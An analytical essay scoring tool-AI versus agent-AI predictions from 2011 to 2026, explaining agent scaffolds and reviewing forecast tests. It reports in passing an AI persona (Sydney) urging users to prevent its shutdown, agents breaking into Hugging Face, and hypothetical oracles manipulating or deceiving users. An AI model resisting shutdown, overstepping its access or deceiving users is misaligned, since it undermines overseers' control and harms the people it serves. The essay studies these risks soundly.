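# Tool AI versus Agent AI: How the Predictions Held Up by 2026

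## What did each side of the tool versus agent debate predict?

The tool AI versus agent AI debate is about what form advanced artificial intelligence will take and which form people could use safely. A tool AI works out an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent AI decides what to do and does it, without a person approving each step. The debate began in 2011 among people who feared that a machine far more capable than humans could do catastrophic harm. In most versions of that fear the machine acted on its own, and sceptics asked why anyone should expect it to act at all.

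Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised the question and expected AI to take the form of tools. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on making advanced AI "friendly" to humans, disagreed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen also disagreed, in different ways. In 2019 the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed instead that general AI would consist of many task-focused systems, or AI services, working together. Most of these writers were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do almost any intellectual task a person can.

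Most of the texts were written before the systems that now test their predictions existed. Those systems are built around a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text. The model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage, when it learns from a large body of existing writing and takes no action in the world. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that are rewarded. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it a memory and the means to act, such as a web browser or a command line. The same model can therefore be a tool in a chat window and an agent inside a scaffold.

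### Report or execute

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, first argued the idea through, over a call and then six weeks of emails. Jaan Tallinn is a programmer and co-founder of Skype who thought well of the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky gave the idea its full statement on 11 May 2012, in a long critique of the Institute whose relevant part circulates separately as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. (Gwern's essay puts the critique in 2013, which is a slip.)

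Karnofsky's usual example was Google Maps. The program compares possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and request another. The software has no quantity of its own to maximise, whether or not the driver follows its route, so he saw no reason for it to trick anyone. He thought the same of Google Search and the chess engine Rybka. IBM's Watson chose and gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily list its candidate answers with a score beside each.

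Karnofsky then generalised. Tools and agents share a first step, which is to calculate the action that would maximise some parameter, given an existing set of data. In the second step a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely intermediate effects and the other actions that scored well, while an agent carries the action out. In the emails to Tallinn he had already written the tool as a few lines of code. With plainer names, it runs roughly like this:

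```
goal = interpret(request)
for each action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if goal(outcome) beats the best score so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

Changing `report` to `execute` in the last line makes the program an agent. The rest of the program stays the same, which is why the two sides could agree on much of how it worked and still disagree about the danger. Karnofsky believed that only `predict` needed abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. He pictured it as the human way of turning data into predictions, running on better hardware and on more data than any person could digest. Tallinn replied that `predict` was the part that worried him. He wrote later in the exchange that, because the system was by definition an AGI, the function had become "a rug" hiding every potential problem.

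Karnofsky acknowledged that the scheme depends on programmers being able to separate calculation from action, as they could in nearly all existing software. He also had an intuition, though he was "not highly confident" in it, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out.

An oracle AI, an older idea than the tool, only answers questions, and writers usually imagine it as having the goal of answering them well. In 2011 Karnofsky had called his own system a form of oracle, but by 2012 he distinguished the two. The oracles he had read about were either hostile agents locked in a box or systems carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool, on his account, has no wants. It may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but nothing in it would lead it to deceive the user on purpose. This difference matters because a system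 that cares about answering well could also come to care which questions people ask it.

### Would people connect the tool to the world?

Tallinn argued most forcefully that little separates the two designs. He said a powerful predictor that only responds when asked becomes a powerful optimiser once someone connects it to a "trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal. His example was a loop that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets to send over the internet to lower the oxygen content of the atmosphere. When Tallinn later asked whether adding such a loop would be rather trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely".

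Karnofsky accepted that turning a tool into an agent was probably easy, but he predicted that people would hold back from doing it. He wrote that software acts as an adviser until humans decide to hook it up to something that acts, and that they wait until they are "very confident in the safety of doing so". He was ready to bet that developers would ask an early AGI how to improve it and then consider its suggestions, much as a driver considers a route. He did not think they would give it an open-ended task and full authority to intervene in the world. Tallinn expected rival groups to feel enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for human input. He also expected developers to use an early AGI as a programmer, since software teams always want programming talent.

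Both men thought tool AI could do harm. Karnofsky called the system he described enormously dangerous because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about someone using it to seize power than about the software acting on its own.

Near the end, Tallinn tried to put a probability on Karnofsky's view. In his summary, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure of three things together: that the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. Tallinn himself gave the combination less than 10% based on the number of "ands" alone, and probably less than 1% once he weighed other evidence. Karnofsky said Tallinn's summary was not exactly his position but close enough. He also thought it most likely that teams of people and specialised AI systems would overtake the Institute's research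 before any AGI existed, and he saw a strong chance that everyone in the discussion had the wrong framework. If AGI did arrive, he thought it would most likely be a tool, but he gave AGI only a small part of his total probability.

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was on the original call, and his view was closer to that second possibility. He thought the most likely possibility was that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply to what happened.

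The 2012 post sharpened the claim into the phrase that later writers quote, that tools "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". It can carry two readings. On the weaker one, general AI will be *able* to run as a tool, as practically all software can. On the stronger one, people will mostly run it that way. Karnofsky's grounds support the weaker reading better, though he did say that software "usually does" run as a tool, and in 2011 he had plainly forecast the stronger version. (He revised his view in 2016.)

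Karnofsky also answered three objections in the post. The first was that AGI must come from a program rewriting its own code, and so must be an agent. He replied that a tool could take part in self-improvement for a set number of rounds and then stop, yielding a better tool. The second was that a system needs to act in order to collect data. He replied that a tool would take its data as fixed, perhaps with a few simple pre-approved queries, and would explain what other data it needed and why. He allowed for human approval to loosen gradually, with people dropping particular review steps once experience showed they worked. The third was that people would build agents anyway, in a race for power. He replied only that, even if this were true, the remedy was security against reckless builders, who would ignore any theory of friendliness.

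Karnofsky's post also recommended that the Singularity Institute address tools explicitly, and he favoured using tools to study the safety problem before anyone launched an agent. He wrote that a tool would give people a transparent view of its reasoning, with no reason to fear that it was misleading them. This claim supports a recommendation, but it is also a prediction about how advanced AI advisers will behave, so evidence can count for or against it.

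### Is a report as harmless as it sounds?

Yudkowsky replied a few weeks later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He granted that a "planning Oracle", his name for Karnofsky's tool, might turn out to be the right design, but he denied that it was the obvious one or that it would be safe without the same expertise an agent would need. Readers have often taken the reply as a forecast of agents, but he mostly made these narrower claims.

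He argued that if tools were the obvious answer, other people who had thought about the problem should have proposed them, and he listed many who had not, from John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky to Demis Hassabis. He also disputed Karnofsky's view of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, cars apply stability control without suggesting it to the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He wrote that people notice the small part of software that interacts with them, but that elsewhere human advice usually costs too much or adds too little. He added that AI programmers of the time were keener on self-driving cars than on "just" doing Google Maps.

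Yudkowsky's safety argument focused on the `report` line of code, where the system explains its plan to the user. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, can recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move is a search tree of billions of positions. An oracle might recommend a DNA sequence that makes a cancer-curing protein, and no human could check by hand that the protein folds as claimed. If the designer therefore requires the plan to be understandable, the system has to choose its words for their effect on a human mind, which creates a new problem. Yudkowsky illustrated it with an example from a commenter, in which someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the system reports that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate.

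Yudkowsky also questioned how good such plans could be if the system did no research of its own. Researchers needed decades and a computer cluster to show that any Rubik's Cube position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. Running the brain's native planning faster would not have been enough, so they had to invent new algorithms. An oracle that beats humanity at planning would have to do the same. He judged it "unlikely, but not impossible" that anyone could build a smarter-than-human oracle that did not improve itself.

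In the comments, Karnofsky illustrated his proposal with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. He suggested programming a workable approximation of AIXI to print its best policy in readable form and answer questions about it, but not to carry it out. People would study the output and adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then implement it by other means. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts by summing over a huge set of programs. He argued that neither its users nor its programmers would know what those programs represented internally, so the policy would rest on a model of the world that nobody could read.

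Both men based their arguments partly on what they thought a mind must be. In an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, which Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky had written that even a question-answering AI needs goals "in order to decide how to think". This is a stronger claim than any in his 2012 reply. If he was right, a system that does powerful enough calculation must also have goals.

In his reply, Yudkowsky recommended that society pay full-time specialists to judge which designs are safer. His claims depend on whether the reporting step turns out to be hard, so the spread of agents or tools would not by itself show whether he was right.

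### Search, competition and services

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas together in a classification. Tallinn had passed an early version to Karnofsky in 2011, in which oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns hold an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. In the book Bostrom added tools, which he defined as systems not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* summarises Bostrom's worries. People can box an oracle fairly easily, and for some problems checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. But an oracle might steer its users toward easy questions, or change the world to make questions about it easier to answer. Its operator would also hold immense power. Bostrom held that a tool starts to find dangerous "creative" plans once its abilities are high enough, because a strong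 search for solutions will turn up ones that nobody intended. This is a conditional warning rather than a prediction about which kind of system people will build.

In an essay from about 2016, Gwern predicted that agents would beat tools economically, because removing the human from a process makes it faster and cheaper. He also predicted that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that can choose its own data and computations learns better than one that cannot. He allowed that law and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but expected the pressure for it to continue. He judged that confining AI to tools would not work, but offered no safety plan of his own.

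Gwern's text is also hard to date because he kept revising it. It now discusses GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and cites research from as late as 2022, so only the core argument can count as a forecast from around 2016. In a passage added later, he says the danger of a tool's planning process developing drives of its own had seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3 could imitate agents.

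*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) distinguished task-focused agents from the "AGI agent", a single system that pursues broad goals in the world and rewrites itself to become more capable. Drexler expected task-focused agents to be one kind of AI service among many, alongside translation and engineering design. He predicted that general capability would grow out of the piecemeal automation of research and development, that there would be little practical incentive to build AGI agents, and that they would "follow rather than lead" the use of highly capable AI. He did expect someone to build one eventually, unless others actively prevented it, because so many people want to. He also predicted that pressure in markets and on battlefields would lead people to give machines the tactical decisions, where speed counts. He thought people would have only a weak incentive to give up strategic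 decisions, which have higher stakes and leave time for advice.

Of these writers, only Drexler labelled his forecasts and recommendations as such. He wrote that the services model describes how developers already work, and he recommended that they continue that way because it avoids the classic risks without slowing anyone down. He called it fortunate that the description and the recommendation matched. The test of his forecast is whether AI kept taking the form of services as it grew more capable, since services were already everywhere in 2019, when he made it. He made this test harder to apply by conceding that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe AGI agents.

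### The claims

The writers define tools and agents differently, so the same system can be a tool to one and an agent to another. For Karnofsky, a tool reports a plan and an agent executes it. Gwern ties agents closely to reinforcement learning, so a chatbot that learned partly from rewards but only talks is a tool by Karnofsky's definition and something of an agent by Gwern's. A program that fixes a software bug unsupervised and then stops is an agent by Karnofsky's definition but could pass for one of Drexler's services. The claims below use Karnofsky's definition, which is the easiest to check from outside, except where an author's wording sets a different test.

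| Claim, in brief | Who and when | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives, the default is a tool that advises people | Karnofsky, 2011; 2012 | The most general systems mainly inform people, who then act | The most general systems routinely act for themselves |
| People will not connect a tool to the world until very confident that it is safe | Karnofsky, 2011 | Developers wait for strong evidence of safety before granting powers to act | Developers grant those powers while admitting serious doubts |
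| A trivial added program turns a predictor into an agent | Tallinn, 2011 | Simple scaffolds around text predictors produce working agents | Useful agents need a quite different kind of system |
| A tool has no wants, however capable it is | Karnofsky, 2012 | Strong predictors show no stable aims beyond the task | Goals of their own appear in systems built only to predict or answer |
| Powerful thinking or search brings goals or dangerous plans with it | Yudkowsky, before 2012; Bostrom, 2014 | Harmful strategies appear unasked as capability rises | Capability rises a long way and no such strategies appear |
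| A tool's reasoning will be open to view, with no reason to mislead | Karnofsky, 2012 | Explanations match the actual computation, and advice is honest | Explanations leave out the real reasons, or systems deceive their users |
| Reporting a plan safely is itself a hard problem | Yudkowsky, 2012 | People cannot check advice, or training for good explanations distorts them | Ordinary engineering yields advice that people can check and trust |
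| Competition will favour agents over tools | Tallinn, 2011; Gwern, about 2016 | Users and firms pay for autonomy and remove approval steps | Tools keep their share where agents are available and about as good |
| The ability to act makes a system more intelligent | Gwern, about 2016 | Learning from actions beats passive prediction, even on questions of pure inference | Passive learners match or beat systems that act |
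| General capability arrives as many services, and AGI agents follow later | Drexler, 2019 | The broadest abilities come from combinations of specialised systems | One general model, acting as an agent, leads the field |
| Automating AI research needs no self-transforming agent | Drexler, 2019 | Research speeds up through separate systems with bounded tasks | Most of the speed-up comes from autonomous agents that improve their own successors |
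| People will hand over tactical decisions but keep strategic ones | Drexler, 2019 | Machines act fast at the edges while people set the direction | Firms or states let AI systems decide their strategy |

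## How can these predictions be scored, and who has tried?

None of the twelve claims in the table came with a deadline, and hardly any came with a probability, so they are hard to test. A writer who predicts that agents will beat tools can always say that it has not happened yet. Karnofsky's "default" claim could look right for ten years and then look wrong, and readers cannot tell whether he meant 60% or 95%. Several claims also depend on the arrival of AGI, a term so loose that two fair judges could disagree about whether it has arrived.

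### What people mean by "agent"

A bigger difficulty is the word "agent", which people in this debate use in at least three senses.

An agent in Karnofsky's sense acts without a person's approval at each step. Whether a system does so depends largely on how people set it up, and anyone can check by seeing whether it has to wait for approval.

In a sense closer to Gwern's, an agent is a system trained with rewards on long tasks, where it had to take many actions before receiving a reward. Outsiders know only what the developer publishes about that training.

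Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried about agents that pursue goals of their own across different situations and beyond their assigned tasks. No product setting shows whether a system has such goals. Researchers have to build situations in which a hidden goal would be visible in the system's behavior, and they then disagree about how to interpret the results.

Claude Code, a programming product from Anthropic, shows that a system can fit one of these senses of "agent" without clearly fitting another. It is a scaffold that runs a language model in a programmer's command line. The programmer describes a bug, and the model reads the files, changes some code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. In a cautious setting it asks before it edits a file or runs a command, and in a looser setting it proceeds without asking. By Karnofsky's definition, the same product is therefore roughly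 a tool or an agent depending on which setting the programmer chose. Anthropic trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, so Claude Code probably counts as an agent in the training sense too, though outsiders cannot say how long the practice tasks were. A model that keeps retrying a failing test is certainly pursuing a goal, but the programmer gave it that goal, and one cannot tell from the log of a single session whether the model would carry a goal of its own into the next job.

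If programmers pay for Claude Code and choose the looser setting, then competition does favour agents, where "agents" means systems that act without approval. But the sales figures are almost no evidence of whether markets will select machines with goals of their own.

### The four verdicts

Each claim gets one of four verdicts, based on evidence up to the end of 2026 and on what its author meant by "agent".

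| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held up | Events match what the author said would happen, and no evidence of similar weight points the other way |
| Partly held up | The claim has separate parts or two fair readings, and the evidence supports one and contradicts the other |
| Failed | Events match what would count against the claim |
| Undecided | The conditions the claim depends on have not arisen, or nobody has run the test that would settle it |

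A claim without a date can still fail if it says what people will do by default and they do the reverse for years under no unusual pressure, even though they might change course later. "Undecided" is a separate category from failure, covering warnings about machines far more capable than any that exist and claims for which the evidence would be easy to collect but nobody has collected it.

### Karnofsky's reassessment

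Karnofsky was among the first to score his own prediction. By September 2016 he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises how his views on AI risk had changed, and a longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the reasons.

His main reason was how experts had reacted to the subject. In 2012 he had noticed that few people with relevant expertise endorsed the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He inferred that the experts had a strong counterargument they weren't bothering to state. His best guess was that the argument was the difference between tools and agents, partly because friends in technical fields found the idea intuitive. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked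 in machine learning and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the topic and had no concrete reasons for dismissing it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and was surprised when it was warmly received. He also saw no AI researcher answer the book with anything like his tool argument, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered at all.

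This is a reason to doubt his guess about the experts, but much weaker evidence about what they would later build.

Karnofsky's technical reasons bear more directly on the prediction. After learning more about reinforcement learning, he thought it might make an effective agent "much easier and faster" to build than an effective tool. He also thought that deep learning, which trains large neural networks, made it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers. In 2012 he had known of both possibilities but had felt, by intuition, that each was unlikely, and he had guessed that this kind of transparency was generally achievable. He did not give up on tools, but he saw a greater risk that the approach would "prove infeasible". He said he was not certain he had been right to change his mind.

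The point about reinforcement learning looked weaker for a few years after that, because the most general systems of the early 2020s owed most of their ability to pretraining. Anyone who scored the debate in 2021 or 2022 by the order in which systems were built would have given Karnofsky's 2012 position more credit than he gave it in 2016.

### The 2023 thread

Gwern scored his own rebuttal in about late 2021, when a reader asked how the 2012 critique looked after nine and a half years. He thought the rebuttal basically stood. He cited the collapse of promises that military drones would never act fully autonomously, which is evidence about whether humans must approve a system's actions. He also said that agency looked like the default in any capable system and was "difficult to keep from leaking" in, which is closer to a claim about goals.

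The best-known attempt at scoring the predictions is Ben West's *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. West quoted Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Gwern and asked who had been right. He was responding partly to online complaints about Yudkowsky's record as a forecaster, but he also wanted to know whether AI safety plans that rely on AI staying tool-like were promising.

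JP Addison concluded that "both were fairly wrong". He wrote that a single system was useful for far more things than the tool camp would have predicted, yet was "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had expected so much general ability to require agency. He was tempted to call it a draw, but softened this view after rereading Karnofsky. If Karnofsky had only been denying that AI must be an agent, he seemed to have predicted the world of 2023 rather well.

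The commenter Habryka disputed the phrase "extremely non-agentic". He pointed out that language models predict humans, who are agentic, and mentioned Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had tried to talk users into preventing its shutdown. Addison replied that this was still much less agency than he expected from a system that could pass a law school admission test. ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 before its release, had to coax it into doing things that a rudimentary agent would have done unprompted.

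Another reader credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was ultimately proving more accurate, since people were turning the new models into agents as fast as they could. RobertM rejected the exercise. He argued that if training produces a system that is better than humans at making plans that steer the world, it hardly matters whether its makers also give it the means to act, and people on the internet will do so if the makers don't.

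Much of this disagreement comes from people using the word differently, so they could all have been right. Addison meant how much initiative GPT-4 took when given a task. Habryka was describing the characters that a model can imitate, and Gwern's supporter was describing what developers did with the model afterwards.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, was the only one to name a date. On 10 April 2023 he wrote that AI development was heading by default towards the agentic AGI that MIRI had worried about. He said he would be "very wrong and very surprised" if, in five more years, the leading systems were "still basically autocomplete", meaning that they could not take a long series of actions without humans in the loop and could not learn online (keep learning while in use). He made an exception if these limits resulted from people coordinating to slow things down.

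Kokotajlo's test falls due in April 2028, but he can hardly fail it now, because he fails only if all of those conditions hold, and one no longer does. In its more permissive setting, a coding agent takes a long series of actions without anyone approving them, reading the result of each before choosing the next. It is less clear whether today's agents learn online. They can keep notes between sessions, but the underlying model usually stays fixed until the next release. Still, the test is easy to pass. Passing it shows that AI has moved beyond autocomplete, but not whether these agents are the kind MIRI feared, which depends on their goals.

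(Drexler's 2019 report got its own review from Drexler, and a separate argument over it followed in 2023.)

### A forecast with a date and a number

*Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (November 2023), by Nate Soares of MIRI, made a claim that invited a sharper test. It said that AI's poor performance on long-horizon tasks, such as large engineering projects or a book series with lots of foreshadowing, was "more-or-less the same fact" as its showing little sign of wanting anything. By wanting, Soares meant behaviour, not inner feeling. A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples. Since the real world keeps presenting obstacles, Soares argued, anything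 that reliably completes long tasks must keep steering back towards some target. He added, with less argument, that the target need not be the one its makers intended.

In the comments, Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, asked for predictions that could separate this theory from its rivals and offered his own. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AIs could write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with a randomly chosen novel from a typical American bookstore. The judges would be blinded human raters, or language models that agreed with human raters at least 70% of the time on similar tasks. If that came true, he was 85% confident that AIs "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, which puts the combined claim at about 60%. The combined claim matters for the dispute because an AI's failure to write a good novel would not count against Soares.

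The fiction tests that followed mostly used short texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, collected 10,920 judgments from 28 readers with training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers. For each judgment, a reader compared two passages of up to 450 words that imitated a known author, one by a person and one by an AI. When the AI worked only from a prompt with instructions and examples, the trained readers preferred the human writing by a factor of six to eight, while the general readers favoured the AI on quality. After the researchers trained ChatGPT on the imitated authors' books, the estimated chance that a trained reader would prefer its passage on quality rose from 19.3% to 57.8%, according to Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro*.

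The study came out two months before Turner's deadline and is the strongest evidence on his side. But the human passages came from workshop writers imitating another author, and one of them complained about the time limit. Novelists whose books reach bookstores have usually had an editor and much more time. The 450-word passages were also too short to show foreshadowing, and one participant who admired the AI's humour noted that he had judged excerpts and not a novel.

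Sydney Sears and Deena Weisberg of Villanova University compared three whole short stories from literary journals with three similar ones by "ChatGPT 4.0", with 2,587 participants over three experiments, according to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it*. Readers rated the AI stories higher in quality and found them more absorbing. They also gave higher ratings to stories labelled "human", whoever had written them. More than 1,600 people took part in the rating experiment, each reading one story, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*. The researchers told each reader who had supposedly written the story, sometimes falsely, so the ratings were not blind in Turner's sense. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) was still presenting this study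 as the new evidence a year after Turner's deadline.

Very short stories may also make AI look better at writing fiction than it is. *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, a newsletter essay about a flash-fiction contest that AI won against professionals, attributes the result mostly to the professionals' bad entries and points out that flash fiction takes very different skills than writing a novel does.

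AI has produced whole novels, but evaluations of their quality have been limited. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), ten language models wrote books averaging 49,000 words, and human raters assessed one book from each model. The raters saw five passages per book, answered 30 questions and gave decent scores overall, but they had no published novels for comparison, and the researchers acknowledged that raters may struggle to follow a story of that length. For *I asked AI to write a novel. It's not so bad* (2026), David Corn had Claude write fifteen chapters from a single prompt. He thought the result was not so bad, but he was only one reader and he knew that AI had written it. He also reports that Macmillan US cancelled a $2 million deal for a crime novel on suspicion that its author had used AI. Even if the suspicion was right, a person writing with AI is a different case from an AI writing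 the book.

The choice of judges could also flip the result, and Turner did not say what kind of reader he had in mind. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, pooled five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 annotators, to find out why such comparisons conflict. They found two groups of readers: most non-experts rewarded readability and rich surface texture, while most experts rewarded the development of themes and varied storytelling.

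His fallback, language models as judges, also has problems. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that models agree well with people when ranking story-writing systems, but only moderately or weakly when rating single stories. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, called the evaluation of such long stories "significantly underexplored", and they had to train a special judge on readers' reviews to get closer to human ratings than commercial models did.

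So the 70% forecast is undecided. None of these studies compared whole AI novels with randomly chosen bookstore novels under blind conditions, either by the deadline or in the year after it. A strict referee could score the forecast as a miss because nobody demonstrated the feat in time. A common penalty for probability forecasts is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Turner's penalty would be 0.49 for a miss and 0.09 for a success, while a 50% forecast would get 0.25 either way. But Turner predicted what AIs *can* do, and the lack of a test is poor evidence that they can't. The short-text results tend to support his forecast for ordinary readers, but they provide little evidence about keeping a plot together over 300 pages, which was the reason for choosing novels.

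### Can anyone measure "tool-like"?

Turner admitted that he did not know how to define "as tool-like as GPT-4" in a way Soares would accept. Another commenter replied that this definition was almost the whole disagreement, and that Turner had left it as a to-do item. The commenter compared the line between tools and agents to the line between living and non-living matter, and thought it would take many more scientific insights to draw it well enough to bet on.

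Turner answered that he wanted a bet that people would judge, and did not need a formal boundary. The judges could leave unclear cases unresolved, and could poll AI researchers to rate how much a system seemed to want things. He also asked what Soares was looking at when he said that existing models did not want much. This seems the better of the two arguments, because anyone who says that today's systems lack wants is already assessing them, however roughly, and can't then call such an assessment impossible when someone else wants to use it.

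A third commenter proposed defining the most tool-like system as one that has no unconditional preferences about the world outside its task, and for which a random sample of behaviour has a negligible chance of turning up a powerful optimiser that resists correction. The commenter admitted that an idle rock also meets this definition. They advised people to be careful about where they draw a system's boundary, because a calculator is still a tool when it is part of a larger machine that relentlessly pursues some goal, but the larger machine is not.

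Whether an AI novel-writing system looks like a tool or an agent depends on which parts are counted as the system. *I Let AI Write Three Complete Novels While I Slept* (2026) describes an automatic loop that picks the next chapter from an outline, reads the last 2,000 words, drafts the chapter, criticises the draft, rewrites it and moves on. The language model only returns text when asked, but the loop around it keeps going until the book is finished. Turner had expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds like this. The loop produced three detective novels for about $20 each, though the early chapters needed repairs by hand and the blogger did not test what readers thought of the books.

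Soares's definition of wanting does not specify what counts as part of the system. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that if a system "wants" whatever its prompt asks for, its users can change what it wants by changing the prompt. The usual fears about AI are based on the assumption that users cannot do this.

The 85% forecast is therefore also undecided, and better novels alone would not settle it. A 2026 model that only returns text is as tool-like as GPT-4 in that it doesn't act without approval. Its training probably makes it less tool-like, since developers have relied more on reinforcement learning since GPT-4. Experiments would be needed to determine whether it has acquired goals of its own.

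## Were tools turned into agents?

Tallinn claimed in 2011 that a trivial program could turn a predictor into an agent. His claim is easier to test than any claim about what an AI wants, because people have since written many such programs and anyone can read them.

### The loop

The language model in an agent, like the one in a chat window, receives text and returns more text. Suppose someone asks an agent how much disk space her duplicate photos take up. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, sends the model her request and a description of the commands it can use. The model returns a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold extracts the command from the reply, runs it, and adds the resulting list to the end of the text. It then sends the whole text back to the model, which returns another command, perhaps one that compares two files of the same size. This repeats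 until the model returns an answer with no command in it.

```
text = instructions + request
repeat:
    reply = model(text)
    if reply contains no command:
        show(reply) and stop
    result = run(command in reply)
    text = text + reply + result
```

In Karnofsky's terms, the `model` line calculates what to do and the `run` line executes it. A programmer can turn the agent into a tool by replacing `run` with an instruction to print the command and wait. So Karnofsky was right that calculation and execution can be separated, even in systems far more general than Google Maps. He was less right about how the calculation works. He guessed that intelligence means listing possible actions and scoring each one, but a language model usually writes a single command, sometimes after comparing a few options in words.

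He expected this separation to keep people safe, since programmers could "abstain from writing any 'execution' instructions". But it also made tools easy to turn into agents, because someone could add the execution instructions in a few lines and leave the hard part unchanged.

A person can also do the job of `run`. Early ChatGPT users did this when they copied a suggested command into a terminal and pasted the error message back into the chat. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* joked about a tool that reports its plan for peace on earth and invites the user to press Enter, after which only the crickets are left. Claude Code's cautious setting similarly proposes an action and waits for the user to approve it.

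The tool Karnofsky described took its data as fixed, apart from a few simple queries, but in the loop nearly every command also brings back information the model needs for its next step. Users who approve each command therefore slow down the model's reasoning as well as its actions, which gives them a reason to stop approving each one.

### Does most software ask first?

Karnofsky had based his default picture partly on existing software, which he said "can (and usually does)" run as a tool. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky answered that most lines of code run without anyone being consulted. He also noted that cars change their fuel mix without a pop-up, and that factory robots do the work themselves instead of guiding workers' movements through bracelets with blinking lights. He allowed for exceptions, mostly where people could do something that machines could not yet do. With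 some theorem provers, for instance, a human suggests a route to the proof and the program follows it.

Yudkowsky's claim held up. Nobody seems to have counted, but it is hard to think of a measure by which most of a computer's operations are suggestions. Karnofsky was right that software can work by making suggestions, but his claim that it usually does is true only of the small part of software that people look at.

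This was weak evidence about advanced AI, though. A memory allocator acts without asking because its job is narrow and engineers have tested it thoroughly, and neither is true of a general-purpose model. For about a decade after 2012, the best-known AI products did behave like Karnofsky's tools. Search engines ranked pages and translation programs offered translations. ChatGPT, the most general AI product of its day when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, also fit his prediction by working as an adviser. It could draft an email or write a program, but the user had to send the email or run the program.

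Yudkowsky's reason, that human advice often isn't worth the time it takes, has held up better than his head count. While models were slow and often wrong, checking each suggestion added little delay and was worthwhile. As models get faster, checking holds up the work more, and as they make fewer mistakes, it helps less.

### Early wrappers

People began running models in loops almost as soon as capable models existed. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outside developers, someone connected it to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Google gave its conversational model, LaMDA, access to the live internet not long afterwards, and the start-up Adept set out to turn such models into agents.

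In spring 2023, Auto-GPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, drew a lot of attention but mostly failed at the tasks people gave it. Other attempts did somewhat better. One user reported that a commercial browser agent took about 20 minutes to find the email addresses of two recent hires at a company, because it had to guess them from the pattern of public addresses. By then OpenAI had also given ChatGPT plugins and a virtual machine for running code.

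None of these people waited for strong evidence of safety, though Karnofsky had forecast in 2011 that they would. The 2020 experiment hardly counts against his forecast, because GPT-3 was too weak to do much damage. Later examples count for more. It is hard to believe that OpenAI had good reason to be "very confident" in the agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026.

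The broader prediction, that people would turn tools into agents, held up. One commenter argued in 2012 that anyone with the technology to build a tool AGI could also build an agent AGI, and would want agents at least as much as before.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The early wrappers failed mostly because errors piled up. METR, which was called ARC Evals when it tested GPT-4, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills for any single step. In the paper of the same title, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring this with the "50% time horizon", the time that people typically need for tasks that an AI succeeds at 50% of the time.

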